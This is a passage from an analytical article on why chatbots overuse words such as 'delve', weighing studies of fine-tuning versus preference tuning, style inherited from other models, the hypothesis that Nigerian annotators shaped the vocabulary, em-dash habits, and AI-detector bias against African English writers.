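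For other words, chance or subject matter is a better explanation. "Radar" is on the list because several of the abstracts were about radar, and Instruct stayed on topic while Base tended not to. "Theanine", a compound found in tea, is probably there for a similar reason. The significance test treats each occurrence of a word as separate evidence, but a single abstract about theanine can account for a dozen occurrences. Juzek and Ward recognise the problem with "radar" and suggest that a larger sample would reduce it.

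Instruct might use a word more than Base only because Base uses it too little. The researchers therefore also compared Instruct's text with the real second halves of the abstracts, and 813 of the 814 words were significantly more common in Instruct's text. Underuse by Base is therefore unlikely to explain why these words stood out. But both comparisons use the same Instruct text, so a word that is frequent in it by chance, such as "theanine", will pass both.

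A better check uses 32 words that Juzek and Ward collected from earlier studies of chatbot vocabulary, including "delve", "pivotal" and "meticulous". They found that Instruct used 28 of them more than Base did. The 32 are not fully independent, because they include four forms of "delve" and three of "underscore". The overlap is still impressive, because researchers had found most of these words by studying ChatGPT or papers written with its help, and a different company's finished model also uses them more than its base version does.

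This is the best direct evidence that post-training adds the words. It does not show which part of post-training is responsible, because Instruct went through supervised fine-tuning, safety training and training in the use of software tools as well as DPO. Juzek and Ward consider preference tuning the most plausible cause because none of the other steps is known to make a model overuse words. They then tested whether people prefer abstracts with more of these words, which bears on whether preference tuning could add them. But a lack of earlier evidence that supervised fine-tuning causes overuse is a weak reason to rule it out, and more recent work gives it a large role.

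### Separating fine-tuning from preference tuning

Few developers release the intermediate versions of a model, known as checkpoints. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, releases them for its Olmo models and for Tülu 3, which it built on Meta's Llama 3.1 base model. Post-training for these models usually has three steps: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer.

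Parikh used these checkpoints to find out when models start giving the same answers as each other. The test has 96 requests, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only". The 105 models in the census gave very uniform replies, and 95% of the trees they named were oaks. Each checkpoint answered every request 20 times. Parikh scored each answer in bits by how rare it was among the 105 models, with each extra bit meaning that the answer was half as common. The base version of Olmo 3.1 32B, the largest model tested, scored 5.88 bits. Fine-tuning lowered the score to 2.44, which means the model's answers became about eleven times as common on average. DPO then lowered it only to 2.18, and reinforcement learning to 2.15. Fine-tuning also lowered the score by far the most in two smaller models.

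Part of this drop occurs because fine-tuning also teaches a base model to answer questions, which is separate from taste. Parikh therefore also compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the most popular answers, about six per request. Fine-tuning mostly strengthened preferences that the base model already had. The base models ranked the overall favourite first for 56% to 68% of the requests, against 17% by chance. In Olmo 3.1, the favourite ranked first for 68% of requests both before and after fine-tuning, but its share of the probability rose from 44% to 58%.

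"Serendipity" followed a different course. It is the closest of these cases to "delves" because it is a favourite word rather than a correct answer. Asked about 200 times to pick a word, the Olmo 3.1 base model never chose it. After fine-tuning, the model chose it 14% of the time, more than any other word. The figure fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, so a model can apparently develop a favourite word without seeing it often. The smaller models never chose "serendipity" at any stage, so this pattern may not be typical.

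In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) confirmed on Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 that a model's answers to open-ended questions are already close paraphrases of one another after fine-tuning, before any preference tuning. To study how fine-tuning has this effect, they then fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 base model on about 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors, none about the topics they planned to test. When they repeatedly asked the fine-tuned model for a metaphor about time, it compared time to the same few things, most often a river. The examples had taught it only the form of a metaphor, so the preference for rivers must have come from the base model.

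Fortier and colleagues next added one example per topic and trained the model again. When the example used the model's most common metaphor for that topic, that metaphor's share of the answers rose to 48–92%, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most common, the share stayed at 1–12%. An odd metaphor, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect. They conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a habit but not introduce one.

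Their own results suggest a weaker conclusion. In a follow-up test on the topic of time, the model did learn the sandwich metaphor once it appeared five to seven times in the training examples. Full-scale fine-tuning uses millions of examples, so a word their writers favour could easily appear thousands of times. "Delves" is also much less unusual than the sandwich metaphor, since any base model has seen writers use it after "This study". So fine-tuning could well be enough to make a model use the word habitually rather than occasionally.

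*Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) describes a similar difference between the training stages for tasks such as naming a random colour. Fine-tuning shifts the model abruptly to a new set of likely answers, and preference tuning then concentrates more of the probability on answers within that set. If vocabulary behaves the same way, preference tuning could make "delves" considerably more frequent but would not introduce it.

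### A habit that grew more during preference tuning

The studies above concern ideas and one-word answers. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied a habit of style, the Mandarin construction *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y"). Five commercial chatbots used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as it appeared in the researchers' sample of human writing. To trace its origin, the team gave 1,061 Chinese prompts to 12 checkpoints from five families of open models. Each family had a base model and a fine-tuned version, and Tülu 3 and Olmo 2 also had a version after DPO.

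The construction became more common after fine-tuning in all five model families, and again after DPO in the two families where the team could check. DPO had the larger effect in both. In Tülu 3, fine-tuning added 0.02 uses per 10,000 characters and DPO added 0.15. In Olmo 2, the figures were 0.08 and 0.12.

These changes are small and start from very low rates. Ten of the 12 checkpoints used the construction less than 0.5 times per 10,000 Chinese characters, compared with 0.94 in the human sample and between 2.4 and 8.7 in the commercial chatbots. Most of the open models therefore did not show the overuse that the study was meant to explain. The rise in Olmo 2 during fine-tuning also depends on including answers that hit the length limit. Without them, the construction became less common at that step.

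Peng and colleagues then looked for a cause in the DPO data. In Tülu 3's data, the construction appeared in 86 of the preferred answers and 75 of the rejected ones, out of about 272,000 pairs. In Olmo 2's, it appeared in 253 and 200, out of about 377,000. Once the researchers adjusted for the length of the answers and the amount of Chinese in them, the difference between preferred and rejected answers was no longer distinguishable from zero in either set. Even if real, a surplus of 11 answers in 272,000 pairs would be a very faint signal. If DPO made the construction more common, it probably did so through a broader change of style. The researchers describe their evidence as observational and recommend retraining models with controlled changes to the data.

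### The data may matter more than the method

In Parikh's results, most of the effect comes from fine-tuning, while in Peng and colleagues' results, more of it comes from DPO. The two studies measured different things in different models, but work on Olmo 3 suggests another reason such studies disagree. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared two versions of Olmo 3 7B that went through the same three post-training stages with different data. The Think version reasons at length before it answers, and the Instruct version answers directly. The researchers generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

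The Think model lost 62% of the base model's diversity during fine-tuning. Its answers were already so uniform that DPO had little left to remove, and it lost only another 4% at that stage. Instruct lost 38% during fine-tuning and a further 23% during DPO. Both ended up with a little over a third of the original diversity. Karouzos and colleagues link the difference to the fine-tuning data, since Think's examples were written by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources.

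The comparison is not quite clean, because the developers began Instruct's fine-tuning from the fine-tuned Think model. Instruct had therefore already lost most of its diversity once and then regained some. It still seems that whether fine-tuning or DPO appears responsible can depend on what the developers put into each.

The table sets the studies side by side. Their measures differ, so only the figures within a row are comparable.

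| Study | Measure | Model | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parikh | Change in rarity of one-word answers, in bits | Olmo 3.1 32B | −3.44 | −0.26 | −0.03 |
| Parikh | Same | Olmo 3 7B | −2.08 | −0.38 | −0.10 |
| Parikh | Same | Tülu 3 8B | −3.07 | +0.13 | +0.17 |
| Peng and colleagues | Change in "not X, but Y" per 10,000 characters | Tülu 3 8B | +0.02 | +0.15 | Not tested |
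| Peng and colleagues | Same | Olmo 2 7B | +0.08 | +0.12 | Not tested |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Change in diversity of meaning, as % of base model | Olmo 3 7B Think | −62 | −4 | +4 |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Same | Olmo 3 7B Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 |

None of these studies counted the focal words at each checkpoint, and a loss of diversity doesn't show that those words became more common. Karouzos and colleagues found that the models' wording stayed as varied as before or became more so, even as the meaning narrowed. In story writing, the score for varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while the score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A model can therefore repeat its ideas without repeating its words. A chatbot could also use "delves" once in every abstract and hardly lower its score for varied wording. The obvious experiment is to repeat Juzek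 and Ward's word count on every Olmo checkpoint. It would need no new method, and Juzek and Ward name Olmo as a good candidate for such work.

### Words copied from other chatbots

Even a clear result from that experiment would be hard to interpret, because an open model may have learned its vocabulary from another chatbot. According to Karouzos and colleagues, some of the answers used to fine-tune Olmo 3 Instruct came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. At the rate Juzek and Ward measured for GPT-3.5, 100,000 abstracts of 200 words each would contain "delves" about 3,700 times.

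*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) shows how readily a style passes from one model to another. The researchers trained a classifier to identify which of five chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, had written a text, and it was right 97.1% of the time. When they removed the punctuation and shuffled the words of each text, a classifier was still right 88.9% of the time, so a large part of each model's style lies in its choice of words.

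They then fine-tuned two base models from different companies, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 2, on the same set of conversations written by ChatGPT. Before this training, a classifier could tell the two models' texts apart 96.5% of the time. Afterwards, its accuracy fell to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. The shared training data had removed most of the difference between the models.

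In a second test, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the same base model, Qwen2.5, one on answers from Llama's chatbot and the other on answers from Gemma's. A classifier could then tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. Together, the two tests show that the source of the fine-tuning answers can matter more to a model's style than its base model does. The researchers did not count particular words in either test, and a classifier can also rely on formatting or subject matter. But because word choice is such a large part of a model's style, the copies very likely inherit it too.

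The overlap of 28 words between Llama and ChatGPT could mean that Meta's raters and OpenAI's raters had similar tastes, or that some of ChatGPT's writing got into Llama's training through fine-tuning examples or web pages. An earlier paper on fiction, *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), reports that three chatbots used the same odd phrases in their stories, such as "hung in the air". It suggests that they had overlapping fine-tuning data or that one had learned from another's output.

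Base models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may share preferences before any post-training, even if none copied another. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* reports that the answers of one family's base model, given a suitable opening, could predict what an unrelated family would favour after fine-tuning. The researchers searched for the opening that gave the best match, which makes some agreement likely, but the result is still a reason not to treat every shared habit as evidence of copying.

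An open model may acquire "delve" at a different training step from the one where the habit began, which makes the three explanations harder to tell apart. A jump in Olmo's use of "delves" during fine-tuning would fit the dialect explanation if annotators had written the examples. But if GPT-3.5 wrote them, the jump would reflect whatever had happened to GPT-3.5, including any effect of its raters or reward model. A jump during DPO would be no easier to interpret, because GPT-4.1 or a rule of thumb, not human raters, decided nearly all of the preferences in Olmo 3's data.

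Copying also can't explain how the habit began, because the first model to overuse "delves" must have had no earlier ChatGPT to imitate. OpenAI has not released that model's checkpoints, so evidence about the habit's origins has to come from how annotators use English and which answers raters choose.

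## Do the words come from the annotators' own English?

The dialect explanation began with an argument on X in April 2024. The investor and essayist Paul Graham wrote that a stranger had emailed him a proposal containing the word "delve", which he called a sign of ChatGPT. He added that people use such words only in writing, when they want to sound clever. TheCable (2024), a Nigerian news site, reported that many Nigerians objected. One called "delve" "normal regular parlance in Nigeria", and others said they had learned words like it at school.

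The replies made two claims about English. One was that Nigerians use "delve" more than other people do. The other was that people who grow up where English is not the everyday language learn it from written texts, and so use what one user called "written-first" words. If the first claim explains the overuse, the chatbot probably had Nigerian annotators. If the second does, annotators from Kenya, India or the Philippines could have had the same effect, and the chatbot should overuse many other bookish words too.

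About a week later, the journalist Alex Hern used the argument to explain ChatGPT's style in a Guardian newsletter titled *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*. He wrote that "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States, and that outsourced workers had supplied examples in their own English, so the chatbot ended up writing "slightly like an African".

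Hern's column described a plausible mechanism, but it gave no figures to show that Nigerians use "delve" unusually often, and it did not show that they had worked on ChatGPT's answers. The only worker it named, Mophat Okinyi, was a Kenyan who had moderated content for OpenAI.

The Kenyan writer Marcus Olang pointed to school English as an explanation in a 2025 essay, written after a client said a proposal sounded like ChatGPT and asked for a rewrite with "a more human touch". Olang describes the composition paper that Kenyan children sat at the end of primary school. They had forty minutes, and a place at a good secondary school could depend on the mark. Pupils memorised lists of "wow words" and learned to write that a person "strode purposefully" rather than "walked". Olang traces this style to the English of colonial officials, missionaries and headmasters.

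Annotators play no part in Olang's account, though readers often take the essay as support for the dialect explanation. Olang argues that chatbots learned to write from books, academic papers and legal documents, the same kind of formal prose that Kenyan schools modelled their lessons on. A chatbot and a Kenyan graduate could write alike without either having learned from the other. Olang's examples of shared habits are mostly balanced sentences and connecting words such as "furthermore", not "delve".

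### Who wrote and ranked the answers

African workers have done many kinds of work for AI companies, but only those who wrote answers or chose between them could have passed on their English to chatbots.

OpenAI surveyed the annotators for its 2022 training method, who both wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs. Nineteen of the roughly 40 replied. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22%, and Americans 17%. The other seven nationalities had one person each, and Zimbabwean was the only African nationality. The survey was voluntary, so some of the annotators who didn't reply may have been Nigerian. These annotators also worked on a predecessor of ChatGPT, and OpenAI may have hired different people later. Still, it is very unlikely that most of the 40 were Nigerian.

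OpenAI's best-known African workers were Kenyans who labelled toxic text. In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023) reported for TIME that OpenAI signed three contracts with the outsourcing firm Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total. Around three dozen workers read passages describing sexual abuse, hate speech and violence and marked what each one contained. Three of them said they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, though Sama put the number at 70. They took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Sama ended the work early, in February 2022, because it was so distressing.

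OpenAI used the labels to build a detector that could keep such material out of ChatGPT's answers and later training text. A label such as "hate speech" contains none of the labeller's vocabulary. The detector could affect which texts a model learned from, but there is no obvious reason why a filter for violent and sexual material would favour "delve". The Kenyan contract is therefore poor evidence for the dialect explanation, although some articles cite it.

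A better candidate is Remotasks, a platform that the data company Scale AI used to give piecework to people around the world. Its tasks in Kenya included copywriting and AI model training (Musau, 2024, *Remotasks users unable to access popular online gig site*). The Washington Post (2023) named Meta and OpenAI among Scale's clients. Remotasks workers could well have written or ranked answers for either company.

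It is hard to go further than "could well have". Scale AI's *Scale and Remotasks* (2023) explains that the company set up Remotasks as a separate platform to protect its customers' confidentiality. Scale also handles data that has nothing to do with chatbots, such as laser scans from cars, so knowing that a company was a client does not show what Nigerians did for it. Alex's *African AI data workers are being locked out* (2024) says that OpenAI used Remotasks, but not for which tasks.

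Remotasks cut off workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan in March 2024, according to Gold's summary of reporting by the news site Rest of World. An email to Kenyan users, quoted in *Popular online gig site Remotasks ceases Kenyan operations* (Wanga, 2024), gave the date as 8 March but no specific reason. *Nigeria's AI Training Workers Are Being Locked Out* (Okeke, 2026) reports that Nigerians were still largely shut out of the better-paid platforms in May 2026. If Nigerian annotators influenced chatbots directly, they most likely did so before the spring of 2024.

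### Testing for a regional preference

Even if Nigerians did write and rank the answers, they could pass on a regional habit of overusing these words only if Nigerian English had that habit. In 2024, Juzek and Ward compared how often the focal words appear in different varieties of English, using the International Corpus of English, a set of text collections from countries where people use English. They found no variety in which the words were especially common and concluded that their first analysis did not support the Nigerian hypothesis.

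Most of the collections contain only about a million words each, which is very little for words this rare. Suppose most English speakers use a word once per million words and Nigerians use it four times. About 9% of million-word Nigerian samples would still contain it once or not at all. If ten other varieties used it at the ordinary rate, there would be a 57% chance that at least one of their samples contained it three or more times. A fourfold preference would therefore be hard to tell from chance, especially since Juzek and Ward looked at "delve", "delves", "delved" and "delving" separately.

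A million words is enough, however, to detect a very large difference. If speakers of some variety of English used "delves" as often as ChatGPT-3.5 did in its abstracts, their sample would contain it about 183 times, and Juzek and Ward could hardly have missed it. So the test can't rule out a modest regional preference, but it does rule out a variety in which people already write like ChatGPT. Researchers could look for smaller differences in a collection of about 1.9 billion words from web pages in 20 countries.

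### Llama before and after the Remotasks closure

Chooi tested whether a chatbot's style changed after Remotasks closed to Nigerian annotators. The study is a natural experiment, in which an event outside the researcher's control divides the cases into two groups. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, when Nigerians could still use Remotasks, and Llama 3.1 in July 2024, more than four months after the closure. Chooi left out Llama 3 because Meta released it only six weeks after the closure, so Nigerians might have worked on it.

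For each generation, Chooi took a base model and the chatbot Meta had made from it. All four models answered the same general questions and requests from two standard test sets, producing between 220,000 and 260,000 words each. Chooi compared their answers with two collections of human writing. The Nigerian collection was the written part of the International Corpus of English for Nigeria, about 400,000 words. The American collection was a sample of about seven million words from the Corpus of Contemporary American English, excluding its transcripts of speech and television.

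The comparison uses pairs of neighbouring words, such as "it is" or "of the". For each collection, Chooi calculated what share of all pairs each pair made up, and then measured how far apart two sets of shares were with the Jensen-Shannon distance:

D(P, Q) = √[ ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M) ], where M = ½(P + Q)

P and Q are the shares of each pair in the two collections, M is their average, and the sums run over all pairs. The distance is 0 if every pair has the same share in both collections and 1 if the collections have no pair in common. For example, if two writers use only the pairs "it is" and "it's a", and one uses "it is" 90% of the time and the other 50%, the distance is 0.38.

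Chooi subtracted each model's distance to the Nigerian text from its distance to the American text, so a higher result means the model is closer to the Nigerian text relative to the American text.

| Model | Distance to Nigerian text | Distance to US text | US minus Nigerian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2, chatbot | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
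| Llama 3.1, chatbot | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

The two base models have the same result. Post-training raised the figure by 0.0033 in Llama 2 and lowered it by 0.0016 in Llama 3.1. The difference between those changes, 0.0049, is the difference-in-differences, which removes any effect that post-training has on both generations alike. The remaining difference should reflect something that changed between the generations, and Chooi suggests that it was the loss of the Nigerian annotators.

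The shifts are small, and post-training moved both chatbots away from both collections, so "closer to Nigerian English" is true only relative to American English. Llama 2, for example, ended up 0.0033 further from the Nigerian text and 0.0066 further from the American text. Chooi reports no margin of error for any of these figures, and it is unclear how much they would change if the models answered the questions again.

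A bigger problem is that both base models were already closer to the Nigerian text than to the American text, by 0.0149, before any annotator had worked on them. That gap is more than four times the shift that post-training caused in Llama 2. Regional English is unlikely to explain it, because the models had learned from an internet where, as Chooi says, American English predominates. The two collections probably differ in genre or subject matter, and their very different sizes may also affect the distances. If Meta trained Llama 2 to write more like a report or an encyclopaedia, the model could have moved towards the Nigerian collection because that collection contains more writing of this kind. Chooi names the mismatch between the collections as a key limitation and could not find American and Nigerian collections with similar contents.

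### Contractions

To see which pairs accounted for the shift, Chooi scored each pair by multiplying two numbers: how much more common it was in the Nigerian text than in the American, and how much more post-training had increased it in Llama 2 than in Llama 3.1. Pairs that were more common in the Nigerian text and more typical of the Llama 2 chatbot included "it is" and "is not". Pairs that were more common in the American text and more typical of the Llama 3.1 chatbot included "it's a" and "it's not".

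Chooi connects this to the way Nigerians learn English. Most learn it at school, not at home, and formal English is a mark of education, so writers tend to avoid contractions. This applies the school-English argument to a feature that researchers can count. However, the evidence about Nigerian usage is mixed. Chooi cites a survey at a Nigerian college in which 87% of students used contractions in their writing, but argues that the survey's existence suggests a lingering stigma against them.

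Post-training pushed Llama 3.1 towards contractions, so Chooi concludes that avoiding them is specific to Llama 2 and that post-training does not make every chatbot more formal. This is reasonable, but it does not show that Nigerian annotators caused Llama 2's avoidance. Meta may have wanted Llama 3.1 to sound more conversational, or chosen different example answers.

The other entries in the two lists also suggest a difference in genre. Llama 2's list includes "such as", "can be" and "by the", which are common in explanations of any kind. Llama 3.1's includes "i was", "and then" and "like a", which suggest stories or casual talk. The scoring method also selects the pairs that best fit the pattern, so it would have produced a Nigerian-looking list for Llama 2 even if the pattern had arisen by chance.

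### "Delve" in the same texts

Chooi also counted the word pairs that contained "delve", "delves" or "delved". The rates per million in the last column follow from the counts.

| Text | Pairs with "delve" | All pairs | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian English | 5 | 400,782 | 12.5 |
| US English | 22 | 7,004,385 | 3.1 |
| Llama 2, base | 1 | 256,597 | 3.9 |
| Llama 2, chatbot | 7 | 223,695 | 31.3 |
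| Llama 3.1, base | 2 | 243,634 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1, chatbot | 12 | 243,718 | 49.2 |

The Nigerian rate is four times the American one, which gives some support to Hern's claim about Nigerian usage. At the American rate, a collection the size of the Nigerian one would contain 1.3 such pairs on average, and five or more only about 1% of the time. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because most words belong to two pairs, one with the word before and one with the word after. The five pairs could come from as few as three uses of the word, perhaps all by one or two writers.

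The chatbots' counts matter more for the dialect explanation. If Nigerian annotators were the reason Llama 2 overused "delve", Llama 3.1 should have used the word less. Instead, Llama 3.1 used it 12 times and Llama 2 used it 7 times. The difference is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign of the expected fall. The increase over the base model was larger in Llama 2, at about eightfold against sixfold in Llama 3.1, but these ratios are weak support for the explanation because they depend on base counts of one and two. A single extra "delve" from the Llama 2 base model would have halved its ratio. Chooi rightly draws no conclusion about the word from these figures.

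Supporters of the dialect explanation could reply that Llama 3.1 learned "delve" from text written by ChatGPT, which is compatible with the higher count for its base model. If so, we can infer little about Llama 3.1's own annotators from how often it uses the word, and the comparison with Llama 2 cannot support the dialect explanation either.

### Was the closure the only change?

The natural experiment depends on Nigerians having worked on Llama 2, and nobody has documented that they did. Chooi considers it highly likely that Meta used Scale's services and points out that Meta later bought 49% of the company. The Washington Post's list of clients further supports the link between the two companies, but none of this shows that Scale gave Meta's chatbot work to people in Nigeria. Meta declined to comment when AFP asked about its relationship with Scale.

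The closure may not have removed all of these workers, either. In *Scams and Shadow Workers*, AlgorithmWatch describes a WhatsApp group, run by someone with a Kenyan phone number, that offered verified accounts on Outlier, another Scale platform. The accounts were registered in the United States, Canada and the Philippines. Some annotators whom Scale counts as American or Filipino may therefore live in Africa. Meta could also have trained Llama 3.1 partly on judgements it collected before March 2024.

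Much else changed between the two models. Meta trained Llama 2's chatbot with RLHF and Llama 3.1's with DPO. The Llama 2 model in the study has 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the Llama 3.1 model has 8 billion. Chooi notes that the example answers for fine-tuning may also have differed. A single difference-in-differences cannot separate the effects of these changes from the effect of losing the annotators.

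Chooi suggests better tests. Remotasks also closed in Kenya but stayed open in the Philippines, so a shift away from annotators' English should appear for Kenyan but not Philippine English. New Zealand English could be another check, because New Zealand probably has few annotators. The cleanest test would be to fine-tune identical copies of one model in the same way, then train each copy on the judgements of people from a different country.

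### Is the regional rate high enough?

If Nigerians do use "delve" four times as often as Americans, and if they wrote every example ChatGPT learned from, a model that imitated them perfectly would use the word about 12 times per million words. In Juzek and Ward's abstracts, ChatGPT-3.5 used the four forms of "delve" 218 times per million, or 209 without "delving", which Chooi did not count. Perfect imitation would produce about one seventeenth of the observed rate, and less if American or Filipino annotators wrote some of the examples.

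The example answers in OpenAI's 2022 recipe were also short, averaging about 43 tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The training examples totaled roughly 400,000 words. If "delve" appeared in them as often as it does in Nigerian English, they would have contained it about five times.

These figures compare different genres. "Delve" may be more common in scientific writing than in the letters, stories and reports of a general collection, and perhaps Nigerian scientists use it more than other scientists do. Juzek and Ward's data allow a rough correction. The four forms together appear 1.7 times per million words in PubMed abstracts and 8.3 times in arXiv abstracts. If Nigerian scientists used the word four times as often as it appears in arXiv abstracts, their rate would be 33 per million, only 15% of ChatGPT's.

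The gap is smaller for everyday questions. In Chooi's data, Llama 2's chatbot used "delve" 31 times per million words, two and a half times the Nigerian rate. Those rates are based on counts of seven and five, so the difference could easily be chance. In ordinary conversation, a chatbot trained entirely by Nigerians could conceivably use the word about as often as Llama 2 did. But it is hard to believe that any company relied entirely on annotators from one country.

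ChatGPT's excess is also concentrated in one form of the verb. "Delves" accounts for 183 of the 218 occurrences per million and "delve" for only 19, whereas "delve" is the more common of the two in arXiv abstracts. If ChatGPT had learned from Nigerian English to use the verb more often, all forms of the verb should have become more common to a similar extent. The pattern looks more like overuse of a stock phrase, "This study delves into", though asking for an abstract encourages such sentences.

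The arithmetic rules out simple copying, but Nigerian raters could still have slightly preferred "delve" because of their own English, and later training could have magnified that preference into overuse.

### Other traces of African English

If a chatbot learned "delve" from Nigerians, we might expect it to have learned other features of their English too. Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) tested how GPT-3.5 handles ten varieties of English in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*. They had it answer about 50 informal messages in each variety, and checked both the messages and the answers for ten distinctive features of that variety, mostly grammatical. One feature of Kenyan English, for example, is leaving out an article, as in "All I wish you is happy stay".

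GPT-3.5's answers kept 78% of the features in American messages, 72% in British, 16% in Indian, 13% in Nigerian, 10% in Kenyan, and between 2% and 4% in the other five varieties. Any distinctive features the model added were always American or British, never Nigerian or Kenyan. Its spelling was more American than the spelling in the messages it answered, unless they already used American spelling.

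The somewhat higher figures for Indian, Nigerian and Kenyan English may reflect the amount of training text rather than the influence of annotators. Fleisig and colleagues found that the figures rise with a country's population, and suggest that larger populations supply more training text. In most cases the model kept a feature by repeating a distinctive word from the message.

These results are evidence against the idea that ChatGPT writes African English in any broad sense, but they are weaker evidence about "delve", which is a standard word in every variety. Annotators who take care to write standard English for an American client would leave out local grammar but might not notice that they use "delve" more than the client would. The study could not have detected this difference because it measured features that distinguish a variety, not ordinary words that its speakers use a little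 more often.

### The em dash

The em dash offers a second test of the dialect explanation, because many readers also regard it as a sign of AI writing. In *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, Goedecke asked whether chatbots' use of it might also come from African annotators. A dataset of Nigerian English had 0.022 em dashes per 100 words. A historical study of English punctuation found between 0.25 and 0.275 per 100 words in recent prose, more than eleven times as many. If chatbots got their punctuation from Nigerian writers, they should use fewer em dashes than other writers do.

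The two figures come from different kinds of text, and people writing online often type a hyphen where a printed book would have an em dash. Even so, the count doesn't suggest that Nigerian writers prefer em dashes. Goedecke still accepts the dialect explanation for "delve" but concludes that chatbots' overuse of em dashes has a different cause.

Goedecke's preferred explanation for chatbots' em dashes is that the models were trained on old books. GPT-4o used about ten times as many em dashes as GPT-3.5, which hardly used them. Between the two releases, AI companies were looking for more high-quality text, and court filings show that Anthropic began scanning printed books in February 2024. Em dashes peaked around 1860, at about 0.35% of words, so a model that learned from many nineteenth-century books would use more of them.

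This account has the same weakness as the dialect explanation. A rate of 0.35% is 3.5 em dashes per 1,000 words. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) reports 10.6 per 1,000 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Even a model trained only on books from the peak year would fall well short of that. Goedecke calls the theory largely speculation, and wonders why chatbots would copy the punctuation of *Moby-Dick* and nothing else about its style.

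Freeburg instead blames Markdown, a way of formatting plain text that uses symbols such as hyphens and asterisks to mark lists, divisions and emphasis. Much of the web's technical writing uses it. Freeburg argues that models learn that dashes separate units of text, and that the em dash is the only such mark that still looks acceptable in ordinary prose. To test this, Freeburg had 12 chatbots write essays of about 1,000 words, with and without an instruction to avoid Markdown. The instruction removed nearly all headings, lists and bold type, but GPT-4.1 still used 9.1 em dashes per 1,000 words.

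Other chatbots behaved differently. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 9.1 to 0.2, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped using em dashes, although the theory implies that it should still use some. Two Llama chatbots used none under either condition. The Llama 3.1 base model produced four in 8,186 words, or about 0.5 per 1,000, while eight published human-written essays averaged 3.2. Freeburg reads those four as a sign of a tendency that exists before post-training, but a rate so far below the human average hardly needs a special explanation. Freeburg admits that the theory is difficult to disprove, since it attributes a high rate to training that strengthened the tendency and a low rate to training that weakened it.

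The wide differences between companies suggest that post-training largely determines how many em dashes a chatbot uses. Freeburg and Goedecke both mention that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said the company added more em dashes because users liked them. So a chatbot can overuse something that is rare in the writing of its supposed annotators. The dialect explanation for "delve" could still be right, but a striking habit of style is not in itself a reason to look for a group of people who share it.

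### African writers accused of using AI

Whatever its cause, the resemblance between chatbot prose and formal African English can harm the people who write that English. Nigerians replying to Graham worried that professors would treat "delve" as evidence that students had cheated. Hern predicted that African English would come to sound like a machine's, and Olang's client thought that a proposal that had taken days to write did.

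AI-writing detectors may make the same mistake. Olang explains that they often look for predictable wording and sentences of similar length, and that Kenyan schools taught pupils to write smoothly and evenly. Chooi cites work by Weixin Liang and colleagues (2023) that found detectors biased against non-native English speakers. Chooi suggests that annotators could be part of the reason, because their influence would make chatbots' English more like that of their own communities.

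That suggestion goes beyond the evidence. Non-native speakers don't necessarily share a variety of English with the annotators, and a detector that penalises predictable prose would be unfair to careful learners even if no annotator came from their country. Chooi recommends running detectors on collections of Nigerian, Kenyan and other varieties of English to see whether they wrongly flag more of this writing. Until someone does, we won't know how large the problem is for these writers, although the individual cases are real.

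Readers who, like Graham, rely on the word itself can use Chooi's counts to estimate roughly how strong that evidence is. At the rates in the table, "delve" would appear in about 6 of every 1,000 emails of 500 words by Nigerians and in 1.6 of every 1,000 by Americans. A chatbot that used the word as often as Llama 2 did would include it in about 16 of every 1,000. A reader who treated every "delve" as proof of AI would therefore wrongly accuse Nigerians about four times as often as Americans. The word multiplies the odds that a chatbot wrote an email by about ten if the sender is American, but by only about two and a half if the sender is Nigerian. The counts are tiny, so the true ratios could be quite different. Newer chatbots have also largely stopped using "delve", so the word is weaker evidence now than when Graham received the email.

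## Do raters prefer answers that contain these words?

Even if annotators rarely wrote "delve" themselves, they may have slightly preferred answers that contained it. Juzek and Ward tested for this preference twice. They showed people two abstracts for the same scientific paper, one with more of the words chatbots overuse, and asked which they preferred.

### Abstracts with and without focal words

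For the 2024 experiment, Juzek and Ward had ChatGPT-3.5 write two versions of each of a set of short PubMed abstracts from 2020. For one version, they gave the chatbot four randomly chosen focal words and made it revise until the text contained at least three of them. For the other, they banned all 21 focal words and 21 more found the same way. More than half of the versions with focal words had "delve" in the first sentence. The researchers limited pairs with that opening to 15 of the 30 they used, to keep participants from guessing the experiment's purpose.

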